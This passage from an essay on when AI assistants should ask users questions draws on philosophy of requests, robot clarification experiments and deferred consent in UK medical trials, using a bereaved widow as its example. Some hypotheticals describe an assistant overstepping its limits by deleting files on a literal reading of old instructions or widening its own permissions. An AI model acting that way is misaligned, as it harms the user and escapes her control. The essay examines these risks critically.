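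An average cost can also hide large differences between users. In their main estimates, DellaVigna and colleagues assume that refusing costs every household the same. But an average loss of 3 units per question could mean that every user loses 3, or that one user in twenty loses 60 and the rest lose nothing. The total is the same either way, so the difference doesn't matter if the assistant can't tell users apart. But if it knows that a user's husband died five weeks ago, the average is the wrong number to use. Relying on it would fail people unlike the majority, much as Park and colleagues found with guesses.

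The first row of the table also shows how exact the estimate may need to be. With H at 60, asking is better than acting only while the chance of hurting her is below one in fifteen, or about 6.7%. Nobody has data good enough to tell 5% from 8% for a particular question to a particular person, and an agent's own guess may not help much. Zhang and colleagues adapted Dong and colleagues' rule and found that, among the questions it approved, the value the agent predicted for a question did not correlate with the value the judge gave it. They stress that this result concerns their adaptation, not the original method. Still, if agents struggle to predict how useful an answer will be, we have little reason to trust their predictions of how much a question will hurt.

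Many decisions don't need a precise figure. Once acting without permission is ruled out, the assistant should ask only if t + qH is smaller than D. When the loss from refraining, D, is 6, the expected hurt, qH, has to be below 5 for asking to be worthwhile, and a plausible worry about a recent death is enough reason not to ask. When D is 500, the assistant should ask on any reasonable guess about her feelings. A rough estimate of D, which depends on refund periods and deletion dates that the assistant can often look up, will settle more of the cases in between than a refined estimate of H.

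A rough penalty for questions that hurt the user would also be easy to add to existing systems. Zhang and colleagues' formula already has two penalties, and a judge could supply a third by considering whether a question raises a death, an illness or a suspicion about the user. People who have been through such experiences would need to check the judge's scores, as the annotators checked the scores for effort. Until they do, the penalty would be a designer's guess, but leaving it out also amounts to guessing that its value is zero.

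### Can hurt be traded against loss?

Even a perfect estimate of H wouldn't settle whether to add it to L. The best argument for adding them is that designers can't avoid choosing some balance between the two. Even a designer who declines to compare a painful question with a lost archive has to release an assistant that either asks or doesn't. Chen and colleagues' guard, for example, has a threshold that controls how often it asks. They set it to minimize the sum of the rates of needless and missing questions, which gives a percentage point of each the same weight. Any other setting would imply different weights.

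The comparison is also fairly natural when both losses fall on the same person. The widow might well say afterwards that she'd have put up with a painful message to save the photographs, but not to save $30. She would then be comparing H with D herself, and the rule would be a reasonable attempt to predict her judgment.

Weighing delay against hurt is harder to defend when both are added up across many users. Suppose a developer can add a step that checks for a recent death before the assistant asks about someone's accounts. The step delays each of 1,000 users, which counts as 1 unit of harm per user, and spares ten of them a question that would count as 60. The delays total 1,000 units and the hurt totals 600, so the sum favors dropping the step. Many people would keep it anyway because they think a thousand slight delays don't justify hurting ten mourners. The designer could make the sum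 favor the step by raising H, the number assigned to the hurt, but H would then record a decision reached on other grounds instead of measuring how much the question hurts.

Treating each question as a cost means weighing the offence it may cause against benefits such as money saved. People often resist such trades on principle, and psychologists call the ones that offend them most taboo trade-offs. Under this rule, a bill-splitting assistant should ask whether a diner means to pay this time whenever the bill is large enough to outweigh the expected offence. The diner is unlikely to feel better on learning that the bill was large enough to justify the question, and may reasonably think that the assistant had no business making the calculation.

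## The case that some questions wrong the person asked

Suppose that this time the diner isn't upset when the bill-splitting assistant asks about paying, and just pays and forgets about it. H is then zero, so a designer who considers only consequences can object only to the few seconds spent reading the question. Many people would still think the assistant shouldn't have asked. On their view the question wronged the diner, and someone can be wronged without feeling hurt, as when a flatmate reads their diary and they never find out.

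If some questions wrong the person asked, designers can't work out which ones to hold back by measuring distress, and a useful answer won't always make up for having asked. Psychologists have found that people consider some comparisons objectionable in themselves, and philosophers have tried to explain how a request could wrong someone who is free to say no.

### Comparisons that offend

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call a value sacred when a community treats it as beyond comparison with ordinary goods, as it may treat life or friendship. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary good such as money, and a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other.

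Tetlock and colleagues gave 228 people one of eight versions of a story about Robert, a hospital administrator. In half the versions, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, or on things like equipment and salaries. In the other half, he had one liver and had to choose which of two sick boys would get it. Each version also described what he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. The researchers combined participants' ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

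When Robert quickly chose Johnny over the money, the outrage score was only 1.51. When he made the same choice after long thought, it was 3.43. That is still below the middle of the scale, so participants didn't exactly condemn him, but they judged him more harshly for needing to think about it. When he had to choose which of two boys would get a liver, the effect reversed, and slow decisions drew less outrage than quick ones (3.18 against 4.37).

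A question can put the user in Robert's position. If an assistant asks the widow whether her husband's account is worth $30, she has to consider the comparison in order to reject it. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student political activists whether they would help stop a proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives were more willing to help if they had just read a list of things for sale that included votes and body parts (about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 4.4 for those who hadn't yet read it). The researchers allow that these students may have felt tainted by the thought and wanted to reaffirm their values, or that the list may have made the threat seem more real. Libertarians, who mostly didn't mind such sales, showed no change, so an assistant can't assume that everyone finds the same comparisons offensive.

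These people were judging a man rather than software, and none of them were making decisions about their own families. Still, the results give some reason to word such questions carefully. "Your husband's plan renews tomorrow for $30. Shall I cancel it?" presents the account as an expense. In the version with the expired card, the assistant could truthfully present a choice between her photographs and her day of rest. She would probably regard both as sacred, and might then take hesitation as respect.

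Outrage doesn't prove that anyone has done wrong, since people have been outraged by many harmless things. That takes an argument.

### Asking for a lift and accepting one

In *Why Not Ask?*, Mossé imagines a well-paid investment banker with a flight to catch and a colleague who knows the banker only from work. The metro to the airport takes 35 minutes and costs $5, while the colleague would have to drive half an hour to somewhere they hadn't planned to go. Most people would find it off-putting if the banker asked for a lift, but would see nothing wrong with accepting one if the colleague offered. It is likewise off-putting to ask for a bite of an acquaintance's dessert but fine to accept one, and Mossé thinks the same is true of a sister's kidney.

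This is puzzling because the drive is the same in both cases, and so is the colleague's obligation once they have agreed to it. Mossé's explanation is that someone who makes a request exercises a normative power, the ability to change what another person has reason or duty to do by saying so. Before the banker asked, the colleague had no particular reason to drive to the airport. The request creates one and puts the colleague in what Mossé calls a double-bind. Agreeing takes up part of the evening, while declining means passing up a chance to show good will, which gives the colleague some reason to wish they had said yes.

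An offer doesn't create a reason in the way a request does. Being asked can explain why someone did a favour, but being offered something doesn't explain why they accepted it, unless they also wanted it or felt awkward about refusing.

Mossé thinks a request wrongs someone only if it sets back interests that are weighty enough, both in themselves and compared with the other interests involved. Asking someone to pass the salt doesn't wrong them, because passing it is almost no trouble. A drowning swimmer who asks for a life jacket doesn't wrong anyone either, because the swimmer's need far outweighs the trouble of throwing one.

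Mossé accepts that a simpler explanation, the awkwardness of refusing, is often part of the problem, but argues that it isn't the whole problem. Even if the person had a polite excuse ready and the asker showed no disappointment, it would still seem wrong to ask a friend to return a trivial $5, or to ask someone for an apology. Also, a promise made under coercion doesn't usually bind the person who made it, whereas the colleague who agrees to the drive is committed to it. The reluctance to say no that economists measured on doorsteps around Chicago could include both awkwardness and Mossé's kind of regret, and their experiment wasn't designed to separate the two.

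The regret seems the weakest part of the argument. Many people turn down a request for a lift and never think of it again. Mossé replies that regret means only a partial preference that things had gone otherwise, and that repeated regrets can erode people's sense of themselves as considerate. The reply is more convincing when the requests keep coming. In another of Mossé's examples, Natalya's colleagues regularly turn to her for emotional support. Each request is small, but together they add up to a lot of unpaid work and keep her from doing her job.

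### Disregard and distrust

*Address and Response* (Khokhar, 2022) describes requests that seem wrong even though they leave the person asked no worse off. At a Fourth of July parade, a woman asks a Muslim stranger to take off her hijab because it makes the woman's elderly father uncomfortable. The stranger scoffs and refuses, and the woman says that's fine and goes back to her place. The stranger isn't humiliated or frightened, and has nothing to regret.

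The double-bind can't explain what is wrong here, because the request gives the stranger no reason at all to remove her hijab. Mossé agrees about that. Khokhar's explanation starts from what the woman was trying to do:

1. To request something is to try to give the other person a reason to do it.
2. The woman must therefore have thought it at least possible that her request would create such a reason.
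3. It could do so only if her father's discomfort mattered enough, compared with the stranger's religious commitment.
4. By asking, she expresses too little regard for that commitment, whatever the answer turns out to be.

A request that would otherwise wrong someone may not do so if the asker's need is important enough. In a variation, the woman explains that her husband becomes enraged at the sight of a hijab and that she fears he will take it out on her when he is drunk. Khokhar doesn't think this request wrongs the stranger, even though it asks for the same sacrifice.

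Repetition can also turn an acceptable request into a wrong one. A shy man asks his friend to sing a song with him at karaoke. She doesn't much like the song, and the bar allows only one song each, but she agrees to help him get over his nerves. She agrees again the next week. Khokhar thinks he wrongs her slightly when he asks a third time, because by now he should see that she would like a turn of her own. Likewise, a reminder from an assistant can be worse than the first message even if the wording is identical.

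Khokhar argues that a request can wrong someone even when it leaves them free to refuse, and so seems to respect their right to decide. For example, someone who asks loving parents to lend out their children as slaves for a week still wrongs them, even after adding that it's entirely up to them. Designers often appeal to the same freedom when they point out that users can always tap "no".

*Wronging by Requesting* (Laskowski and Silver 2022) focuses on requests between people who are close. An earlier draft, *Standing, Requesting, and Wronging*, describes two old friends, Stefan and Eva, at a bar. Stefan buys the first round. When they finish it, he says that he bought the last one and asks Eva to buy the next. She was always going to, and both of them know it. By asking, Stefan shows that he doesn't trust her to see for herself what she has good reason to do, and their friendship requires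 that trust.

This explanation fits the bill-splitting assistant closely, but it applies only where people have already established trust. Laskowski and Silver don't think it's disrespectful to distrust a stranger who offers to buy you a drink, so a shop that asks for payment in advance doesn't wrong its customers.

Laskowski and Silver also accept that a strong enough reason can justify asking. In their other example, Aoife has helped pay for her son's wedding and asks the couple to play traditional Irish music, though the couple don't like it. If some relatives were likely to turn violent without it, she might be justified in raising the matter. Even then, they suspect that she should tell her son about the relatives rather than make a request. An assistant often has the same choice between giving someone a fact and asking them for a decision.

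### If requests only point to reasons

In *What Makes Requests Normative?*, Weltman (2023) denies that requests create reasons. If you ask me for the salt, I learn that you want it, and your wanting it is my reason to pass it. That reason existed before you spoke, and I could have learned of it another way. Weltman admits that few philosophers like this view, but argues that it is simpler than the alternatives because everyone already accepts that requests convey information.

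If Weltman is right, any reason the colleague has to help was there before the banker asked, so the request can't be wrong for creating one. Mossé sets this dispute aside, but it matters a good deal to the argument. A defender could say that the colleague had nothing to regret until the banker asked, because people don't regret passing up chances they never knew about. The wrong would then lie in making the colleague aware of the reason. But the banker could also do that with a hint, by sighing about the flight and how much they hate the metro. Such hints often do feel as much of an imposition as a direct request.

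Turning a troublesome question into a statement may therefore not fix it. "The storage plan renews tomorrow" gives the widow nearly the same information as "Shall I cancel it?" If the burden comes from having to know and think about the plan, the statement only spares her from having to reply.

The other two accounts hold up better if Weltman is right. Laskowski and Silver's account even needs something like Weltman's view, because Stefan can distrust Eva's response to her reasons only if she had them before he asked. Khokhar would have to drop the first step, but the request can still be an insult, because it also reveals what the asker thinks. In one of Weltman's examples, two people share a cat and one asks the other to clean the litter box. If the job is overdue, the request may show that the asker is annoyed or worried. If the other person has never been late, the asker is being a jerk.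 The woman at the parade likewise reveals how little she thinks the hijab matters, whether or not requests create reasons.

### Is "Shall I cancel it?" a request?

Most of an assistant's questions look more like offers. When it asks "Shall I cancel it?", the assistant would do the work and the user would benefit. On Mossé's account, an offer doesn't by itself create a reason to accept. The widow lets nobody down if she ignores the message, and she has no cause to feel ungenerous towards the software. So if the message wrongs her, the double-bind doesn't explain why.

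Some offers are also requests. In Mossé's example, Miles offers his best friend Jack the role of best man. Miles is also asking Jack to do it, so Jack can't turn him down without a good excuse. Whether an assistant's question works as a request depends on what happens if the user says nothing.

If a task stops until the user answers, the user loses something by staying silent. Suppose the widow asks her assistant to book travel for a family gathering, and it won't book anything until she says whether her husband's seat should go to someone else. She must either answer a painful question or go without the tickets. If the tickets are only for her, this resembles Mossé's double-bind but isn't quite the same, because she would regret losing them for her own sake. If her sister is waiting to travel with her, staying silent also lets her sister down, which makes it a true double-bind. The assistant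 could avoid this by booking the seats that aren't in doubt and leaving the other one for later.

A question is also a request if the answer mainly benefits someone else, and the clearest examples are questions that serve the operator. Suppose the assistant has just helped the widow write to the pension office about her husband's death, and a box appears asking her to rate the conversation. She gains nothing by answering, and the operator has put its wish for feedback ahead of her grief. A prompt to share her data for product improvement would be a request for the same reason. The law requires some consent prompts, but an operator could easily drop the rating box, and it is the strongest candidate for removal on the grounds that it wrongs the user.

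Assistants also send requests to other people. An agent that can write emails could ask six colleagues for a lift to the airport in the time it takes the banker to find one phone number. Embarrassment normally limits how many favours people ask for, and software removes most of it. The colleagues would still be in the position Mossé describes, because the requests come from a person they know. They also can't change the settings of someone else's assistant. Natalya's colleagues would cause her more trouble if each had an agent looking for someone to talk to.

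On two accounts of requests, a request that came only from the software might give the person no reason to grant it. According to Weltman, the philosopher David Enoch thinks a person who makes a genuine request must intend to give a reason, and must intend the other person to recognise that intention. Philosophers disagree about whether software can intend anything. Khokhar traces the power to request to its place in valuable relationships like friendship, and it isn't clear that people have relationships of that kind with their assistants.

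On Weltman's view, it hardly matters whether an assistant wants anything when it asks a question. Someone who accepts $5 to ask Val for a book they don't want still gives Val a reason to hand it over, in the sense that it's reasonable for Val to act on what the request seems to reveal. An assistant's question can also reveal something true and important, such as the date the photographs will disappear.

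### What people read into a machine's question

Khokhar's account raises a harder problem, because it isn't obvious that software can show disregard for anyone. Khokhar's closest case is a version of the parade example in which the woman's five-year-old son asks the stranger to take off her hijab. He uses the same words as his mother but doesn't seem to wrong the stranger. Either his request doesn't express disregard, or it does but nobody could expect him to realise it.

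An assistant has less excuse than the child. A current language model can explain at length why a hijab matters to the woman who wears it, so people can reasonably expect it to take that into account. Even if the model can't wrong anyone, the adults who built and deployed it can. When a bank knows a customer has died but doesn't bother to stop its computer from sending him a cheerful letter, the family usually blames the bank rather than the computer.

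Distrust is harder to attribute to software. If an app asks every user to confirm every deletion, the question reveals nothing about any one of them. But if the bill-splitting assistant asks only one diner at the table to confirm their share, that diner will wonder why. An assistant that tailors its questions to each user may therefore ask fewer of them but make each one more pointed. If one of the diner's friends set up the assistant, its question can also express that friend's distrust, even if the friend never saw the wording.

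Experiments with robots from 2018 to 2020 give some evidence that people read attitudes into a machine's questions. They concern a fault in how robots handled language at that time. If a command was ambiguous, the software asked what the speaker meant before any other part of the system had checked whether the command was acceptable. Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, imagine someone telling a robot to run over Tina, and the robot asking which Tina. The robot might refuse to harm either of them, but the question makes it sound willing to run one of them over.

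In their experiment, 47 people read about a robot standing in front of two important laboratory computers. They rated, from 1 to 7, whether it would be permissible for the robot to destroy one, whether the robot would think so, and whether it would obey an order to do it. They then read that someone had told the robot to destroy the computer, and that the robot had asked whether that person meant the left one or the right one. Afterward they answered the same questions.

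| Rating from 1 to 7 | Before the robot's question | After it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot would think it permissible | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| The robot would obey | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| It would be permissible | 2.4 | 3.8 |

The first two changes would be expected if a clarifying question implies that at least one answer is acceptable. The third is more surprising, because the participants themselves objected less to the act. For each rating, the data were more than 1,000 times as probable if the question raised the rating as they were if it didn't.

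That comparison had no control group, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, added a control group and used videos of a real robot. A person told the robot to knock over a computer in one video and to inspect a computer in the other, and both times the robot asked which one. They again found that the question about knocking over a computer misled people about what the robot would be willing to do and weakened their own norm against doing it.

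As a fix, Jackson and Williams (2020) proposed in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* that the robot check each possible meaning before it asks anything. The software simulates carrying out each interpretation and notes any that would be forbidden or impossible. If several acceptable interpretations remain, it asks the speaker to choose among them. If only one remains, it states that assumption and goes ahead. If none remain, it explains why it can't comply.

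Jackson and Williams tested this on 80 people, who watched a man tell a robot to steal "the cash box" when there were two. Some saw the robot ask which box he meant, and the rest saw it explain that stealing either one was forbidden. Those who saw the explanation considered the theft less permissible, and the data were about 19 times as probable if the explanation had this effect as if it didn't. They were also much surer that the robot would object to the theft and considered its response more appropriate. But the test compared a question with a refusal. Hearing the robot call theft forbidden may have strengthened people's objection to it, or it may only have avoided weakening that objection as the question would. Jackson and Williams accept that they can't tell which happened.

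A current language model can consider a whole request before it replies, so it needn't repeat the old robots' mistake. How people interpret questions may have changed less. Suppose the widow tells her assistant to "tidy up" her husband's account, and it asks whether to delete all the photographs or only the older ones. She could reasonably conclude that deleting some of them is a normal part of tidying up. The effect may be weaker in a text message on a phone than it was with robots. Williams et al. argue in *Voice in the Machine* that combining speech with a body creates new risks and makes others worse.

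The participants in these studies were also judging a robot from outside, and it didn't ask them anything insulting about themselves. Still, for Khokhar's account to apply to software, people must treat a machine's question as evidence of what the machine would find acceptable, and the results support this. They also suggest that before sending a question, an assistant could check what the question takes for granted, and drop or reword it if that would be offensive or false. The bill-splitting assistant could write "Here is your share of the bill."

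### How far the view goes

None of these philosophers treats the wrong of asking as absolute. Laskowski and Silver let high stakes justify an otherwise disrespectful request, and Khokhar accepts the request from the woman who is afraid of her husband. Someone who holds this view can agree that, on an ordinary weekday, the assistant should ask the widow about the expired card, because she is about to lose the photographs. Unlike the designer who adds up benefits and burdens, they don't think small benefits to many users can justify such a question. This gives a reason to keep the step that delays 1,000 people by a moment and spares ten mourners a painful question, because removing it would give each mourner a far more serious complaint than keeping it would give anyone else.

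The view also covers fewer of an assistant's questions than its name suggests. In most of the philosophers' examples, the person asking wants something for themselves or their family. The widow's assistant is supposed to be working for her, and its question is about her own account and photographs. If the assistant words the question considerately and asks only once, it's hard to see disregard or distrust in the question. It may still hurt her a great deal, but then the objection is to the pain, and designers again have to estimate H. The argument from wronging is strongest against questions that serve the operator, repeat a request the user has already declined, or imply suspicion of that user in particular.

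Offers can also offend. Mossé points out that someone struggling with their shoelaces would probably feel insulted if a stranger offered to tie them. An assistant would make the same mistake if it offered, unasked, to take over the widow's bank account because it assumed she was struggling. Mossé also stresses that culture largely determines whether an utterance counts as a request and how objectionable it is. The same offer may therefore seem thoughtful in one family and intrusive in another.

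Even Weltman, who gives requests no special power, doesn't accept predicted consent in place of actual consent. If you know that a friend plans to ask you to stop them from ordering unhealthy food, and you cancel their french fries before they ask, you have still overridden them.

Not asking can be disrespectful too. Khokhar argues that a husband who never opens up to his wife or asks for her help may wrong her, because he denies her part of the shared life she has reason to want. People don't share their lives with their assistants in that way, but some decisions are so clearly a person's own that leaving that person out is an insult. If the assistant asks the widow's son every question about her late husband's affairs, she may find out in the spring that for months nobody thought her capable of answering.

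## The case for getting permission earlier, later or from someone else

A year ago, when her husband was well, the widow could have said in half a minute what should happen to their photographs if a payment failed. Her sister may already know what she would want. People who take this view agree that nobody should delete the photographs or charge a new card without permission, but they don't think the permission has to come from the widow herself, by text message, on a Friday night.

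An assistant can rely on permission the user gave earlier, wait for a better time to ask, or ask someone the user has named. It can also take an easily reversed step and report it, or send the user a notice that needs no reply, but neither gives it authority it didn't already have.

### Permission in advance

With standing permission, the widow answers at a time she chooses, and her answer covers many later actions. Suppose that when she set up the assistant, she told it to pay any renewal under $50 with whichever of her cards works, and never to close an account. The plan then renews even if one card has expired, the photographs stay where they are, and she gets no message. An observant user could also settle the next day's deadlines before the Sabbath begins.

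The weakness of early permission is that she has to decide before she knows what will happen. Suppose instead that two years ago, thinking of gym memberships, she told the assistant to cancel any subscription nobody had used for a month. Nobody has opened her husband's account in the five weeks since he died, so her instruction covers it, though she never meant it to. An assistant that follows the instruction literally will delete the photographs and log her instruction as permission.

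Broad permission also tends to widen with use. Permission to renew a plan can turn into permission to buy a bigger one when it fills up, and then to switch to a cheaper provider. Users can limit this with a spending cap, an end date, and a rule that permissions lapse after a death in the family. But narrower permissions bring back more of the questions that advance permission was meant to replace. Setting the limits also requires questions, and some people would rather never hear one like "What should happen to these accounts if your husband dies?"

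### Waiting for a better time

Waiting leaves the decision with the widow and lets her make it when she can think about it. In the original case, waiting would do little harm, because the assistant could ask on the Wednesday after the renewal and she would still have ten days to claim a refund. It shouldn't save all its questions for nightfall on Saturday, when a dozen might arrive together.

Waiting fails when something irreversible is about to happen, as with the expired card. It can also go on indefinitely, since grief has no fixed end. An assistant that is still waiting for a good moment after six months has in effect made the decision itself. A deadline for asking, which the widow can see and change, would prevent that.

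### Asking someone she has named

If the widow has put her sister in charge of the accounts, the assistant can ask the sister, who can approve on the widow's behalf without her having to read the request. Someone who is close to the widow but hasn't been given that authority can't approve for her. Her son, for example, might want the account closed to simplify the estate, and the question may hurt him too because he has lost his father. Asking him also reveals what is in his mother's mail.

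Medical research has rules for such stand-ins. In UK drug trials, *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004* bar anyone connected with running the trial from consenting on a patient's behalf. By the same reasoning, the company that runs the assistant shouldn't answer for the widow. For other intrusive research on adults who can't consent, the Health Research Authority's *Research in emergency settings* tells researchers to seek advice on the participant's "likely views and feelings". An assistant could likewise ask the sister "Would she want to keep this?" instead of "Shall I cancel it?"

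### Reversible steps and notices

A reversible step can prevent a loss while leaving the decision open. In the case of the expired card, the assistant could copy the photographs to storage the widow already pays for and tell her on Sunday. This protects her only if she hears about it in time and can easily undo it. Some steps are harder to reverse than they look. The man whose address Muse gave to a buyer couldn't take it back, and if the widow's account also held private letters, deleting the copies wouldn't undo the intrusion.

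The assistant needs standing permission even for steps it can reverse, but it is much easier to let it take those steps when something is about to be lost than to let it spend money or delete things.

A notice requires even less of her: "The storage plan renews on Saturday. You can get a refund for two weeks. You don't need to do anything." Reading it may still hurt her. A notice is safe if the assistant doesn't take her silence as permission for anything new. "I'll cancel on Saturday unless you tell me not to" is a permission request, because the assistant would take her silence as a yes.

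### How doctors ask afterwards

None of these methods helps if the assistant must act at once, has no earlier permission and can't reach anyone with authority. Doctors who run trials of emergency treatments on children often face the same problem. When a child arrives in the middle of a long seizure, for example, explaining a trial comparing two drugs to the parents and getting their consent would delay treatment. Doctors in the UK may therefore enrol the child first and seek consent later.

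Normally, the 2004 Regulations require someone on the trial team to explain the trial's aims and risks to a parent, who must then give informed consent. Amendments created an exception for emergencies, which has covered incapacitated adults since 2006 and children since 2008. The Health Research Authority lists five conditions for enrolling a child under 16 in a drug trial without prior consent:

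1. The child needs treatment urgently.
2. Staff must also give the trial drug urgently for the purposes of the trial.
3. It isn't reasonably practicable to get consent from a legal representative first.
4. An NHS research ethics committee has approved the procedure.
5. Staff seek consent from a parent or legal representative as soon as possible.

*The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, in force since April 2026, left the exception in place. They generally require an ethics committee to consider each application at a meeting of at least five members, including one with no professional background in healthcare or clinical research. An adult who turned down a trial before losing capacity can't be included in it, even when treatment is urgent.

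"Deferred consent" is a slightly misleading name, because the parents can't consent to something that has already happened. They agree to let researchers use the information collected so far and to let the child stay in the trial. Many researchers now prefer "research without prior consent".

*How parents and practitioners experience research without prior consent (deferred consent)* (Woolfall, Frith and colleagues, 2015) studied CATCH, a trial that compared three kinds of catheter inserted into a large vein. UK hospitals already used all three. Parents of children who came in for planned surgery consented beforehand. In emergencies, staff assigned a catheter at random and inserted it, and a research nurse or the doctor leading the trial at that hospital asked the parents for consent afterwards, usually within 48 hours of admission.

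The CONNECT study's *Research without prior consent (deferred consent) in trials investigating the emergency treatment* (2015) advises recruiters to ask the ward's nurses about the child's condition and how the parents are coping before approaching the family. A nurse the family knows should then introduce the recruiter and ask whether it is a convenient time. The recruiter should explain why nobody could ask for consent earlier and make clear that refusing won't affect the child's care. The parents should have overnight to think if possible, but the recruiter should get their decision before the child goes home.

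If the child has died, the lead researcher at the hospital or a clinician who knows the family decides whether to talk to the parents before they leave the hospital, write to them later, or meet them, perhaps at home. A letter asking for consent should say what will happen to the child's data if the parents don't reply. In a trial of breathing support for infants, the *Protocol for a Group-Sequential Two-Stratum Multicenter Open-Label Randomized Clinical Trial* has staff phone parents they couldn't speak to before discharge, then write, then try again four weeks later. The last message says that if the parents don't respond, the researchers will keep the child's non-identifiable data, so silence counts as consent, but only for the use of records.

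### What parents thought of it

Woolfall and colleagues surveyed parents in the CATCH trial. Of 774 eligible parents, 275 filled in the questionnaire, including 157 whose children were emergency admissions. In the emergency group, 93% were satisfied with the consent process and none were dissatisfied. In interviews with 20 families, about half of the parents who remembered their first reaction to deferred consent had been surprised, and a few had been briefly shocked or unhappy. These feelings usually passed once staff explained the reasons and pointed out that hospitals already used all the catheters. Nobody described lasting upset about the enrolment itself.

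Bad timing caused more trouble. One mother said a nurse came to discuss the trial just after doctors had told her they thought her son was brain dead. Another family heard about it as staff moved their child from the ambulance bed. The family refused immediately, but thought they would have agreed at a better time.

The results probably make deferred consent look a little better than it is, because about half of the parents who answered had already said they were interested in further research. None of the 17 staff who took part described parents reacting badly at first, although some parents told the interviewer that they had. If nurses at the bedside can miss these reactions, an assistant's developer shouldn't conclude from a lack of complaints that the assistant's questions do no harm.

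Only eight of the 275 parents were bereaved, so the CATCH study provides little evidence about people in the widow's position. For *What Parents of Children Who Have Received Emergency Care Think* (2012), Gamble, Nadel and colleagues wrote to 220 families in a meningitis charity, describing a planned trial. Sixty-eight families replied, 19 of them bereaved. About two-thirds of those who answered would have let doctors include their child in the trial before explaining it.

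Survey respondents also said whether they thought it would be better never to tell parents about the trial if their child died. Twelve of the 18 bereaved parents who answered disagreed, compared with only 18 of the 49 parents whose child had recovered. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but it suggests that bereaved people may want less shielding than others want to give them. An assistant that relies on other people's ideas about grief could likewise shield the widow more than she wants. Still, six of the 18 bereaved parents thought silence was better, five of them strongly. There was no agreement about timing either. One mother needed nearly six weeks before she could face discussing her child's death with the consultant.

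For *Doing challenging research studies in a patient-centred way* (2014), Woolfall, Young and colleagues interviewed 17 parents from support groups before EcLiPSE, a trial of two drugs for prolonged seizures. Six were bereaved, and five of them said researchers should approach parents whose child had died. Most advised against doing so too soon, and they wanted a doctor or nurse the family knew to raise the subject. The sixth bereaved parent said a letter would only remind her of that time.

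These parents were volunteers discussing a trial that hadn't started. Several also wanted their child's data to help other children, which gave them a reason to welcome a painful question. The widow has no such reason to welcome a question about a storage plan.

*Planning for success* (Roper, Lyttle and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 143 parents whose children were enrolled when EcLiPSE went ahead. Although 39% had been surprised to learn of the enrolment, 97% understood why staff had asked for permission afterwards, and 90% were satisfied with the process. The study also gives some support to short notices. A few parents saw staff open the envelope that assigned the drug, and a quick explanation made them feel involved. One parent who saw the envelope and heard whispering, but got no explanation, became suspicious.

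A short explanation may reassure people without telling them enough to make a decision. In *Seven-step framework to enhance practitioner explanations and parental understandings*, Roper and colleagues compared recordings of consent discussions with later interviews. One mother could recall nothing of her discussion, which had lasted about three and a half minutes, a month later, though she had also hardly slept in the hospital.

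### Agreeing to what has already happened

Even when most people consent afterwards, some of them might have refused if asked first. Among the parents who answered the CATCH questionnaire, 95% of those asked afterwards had consented to the trial, compared with 86% of those asked first. The two groups had different kinds of admission, which may explain some of the gap, but parents may also see less point in refusing once the catheter is in. If an assistant cancels the storage plan and then asks the widow whether that was all right, she may say yes only because she doesn't want to think about it any more.

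A later refusal also can't undo the act. *Alternative consent methods used in the multinational, pragmatic, randomised clinical trial SafeBoosC-III* reports that doctors enrolled 504 infants by deferred consent, and that the parents of 18 then refused. The researchers lost the data, but those parents still had to live with knowing their child had been in research they didn't approve of. The Danish ethics board rejected deferred consent for this trial because parents aren't generally incompetent to decide, even just after an extremely premature birth. The same reasoning applies to the widow, because grief doesn't make her incompetent to decide.

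Deferring consent can also spread from urgent acts to convenient ones. The CATCH protocol called for about half a millilitre of extra blood for a research test. Most of the nurses interviewed objected to taking it without prior consent, and at three of four hospitals they reported refusing to take blood samples until the parents had agreed. The trial's managers hadn't expected this. The parents interviewed mostly didn't mind about the blood, so the nurses may have been too cautious. But the nurses were able to notice that a rule was being stretched and refuse, and an assistant that stretches its own permissions has no one beside it to do the same.

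### What an ordinary errand lacks

Doctors may act before getting permission because delay could harm the child and because people outside the trial have approved the procedure. Most of an assistant's errands meet neither condition. The original renewal isn't urgent, since the widow can claim a refund after the Sabbath. The case of the expired card is urgent, but nobody independent has decided which emergencies justify using a card she didn't authorise. The operator isn't independent, because it wrote the assistant's rules and may profit when the assistant acts. A second program that approves the assistant's actions, as some coding agents now have, isn't outside review if the same company controls both.

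The child in a trial also needs treatment anyway. In CATCH, the doctors would have inserted a catheter whatever the parents thought of the research, and the trial changed only which of three familiar kinds they used. The widow's assistant has no comparable duty to pay or cancel anything, so its act would not meet the conditions that make deferred consent defensible, even if we called it that.

An operator could create something closer to those conditions. It could publish a short list of emergency acts, such as paying up to $50 to stop the permanent deletion of personal files, and ask an outside panel that includes bereaved people to review it. Users would see the list at setup and could refuse any item. The assistant would treat a refusal as final, as UK trials do, and would report each act at the earliest suitable time. But if users see the list at setup, the operator can ask them to approve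 it then. That standing permission would let the assistant save the widow's photographs without acting first and asking her later.

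## Does being asked hurt people who are bereaved or traumatised?

The widow's case depends on the assumption that a question about her husband's account would hurt her. Psychologists have often tested a similar assumption by asking people about the worst things that ever happened to them and then how they felt about answering. Most people cope better than outsiders expect. But participants in these studies had agreed to take part, and little depended on their answers. Studies of people who had to make a painful decision are less reassuring.

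### Asking about trauma

University ethics boards tend to expect that asking people about trauma will upset them. Jaffe, Hein and DiLillo surveyed 123 trauma researchers for *How Concerned Are Institutional Review Boards About Trauma-Related Research?* About 60% said a board had raised concerns about asking participants what had happened to them, and 14% said a board had turned down a study for that reason. Researchers with a grievance were probably more likely to respond. Six respondents mentioned boards that wanted to keep the most sensitive questions for a clinical interview, presumably to protect participants, although interviews seem to upset people somewhat more than questionnaires do.

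*Does it hurt to ask?* (Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues, 2015) combined 70 samples covering 73,959 adults. Taking part in trauma research caused some immediate distress, but it wasn't extreme. People with a history of trauma or with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were more distressed than others, especially in interviews, while men and women reacted alike. Even the more distressed groups generally found the experience positive and didn't regret it. In the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Study* (2015), a news release about the analysis, Jaffe describes the usual distress as low to moderate and the benefit as moderate to high.

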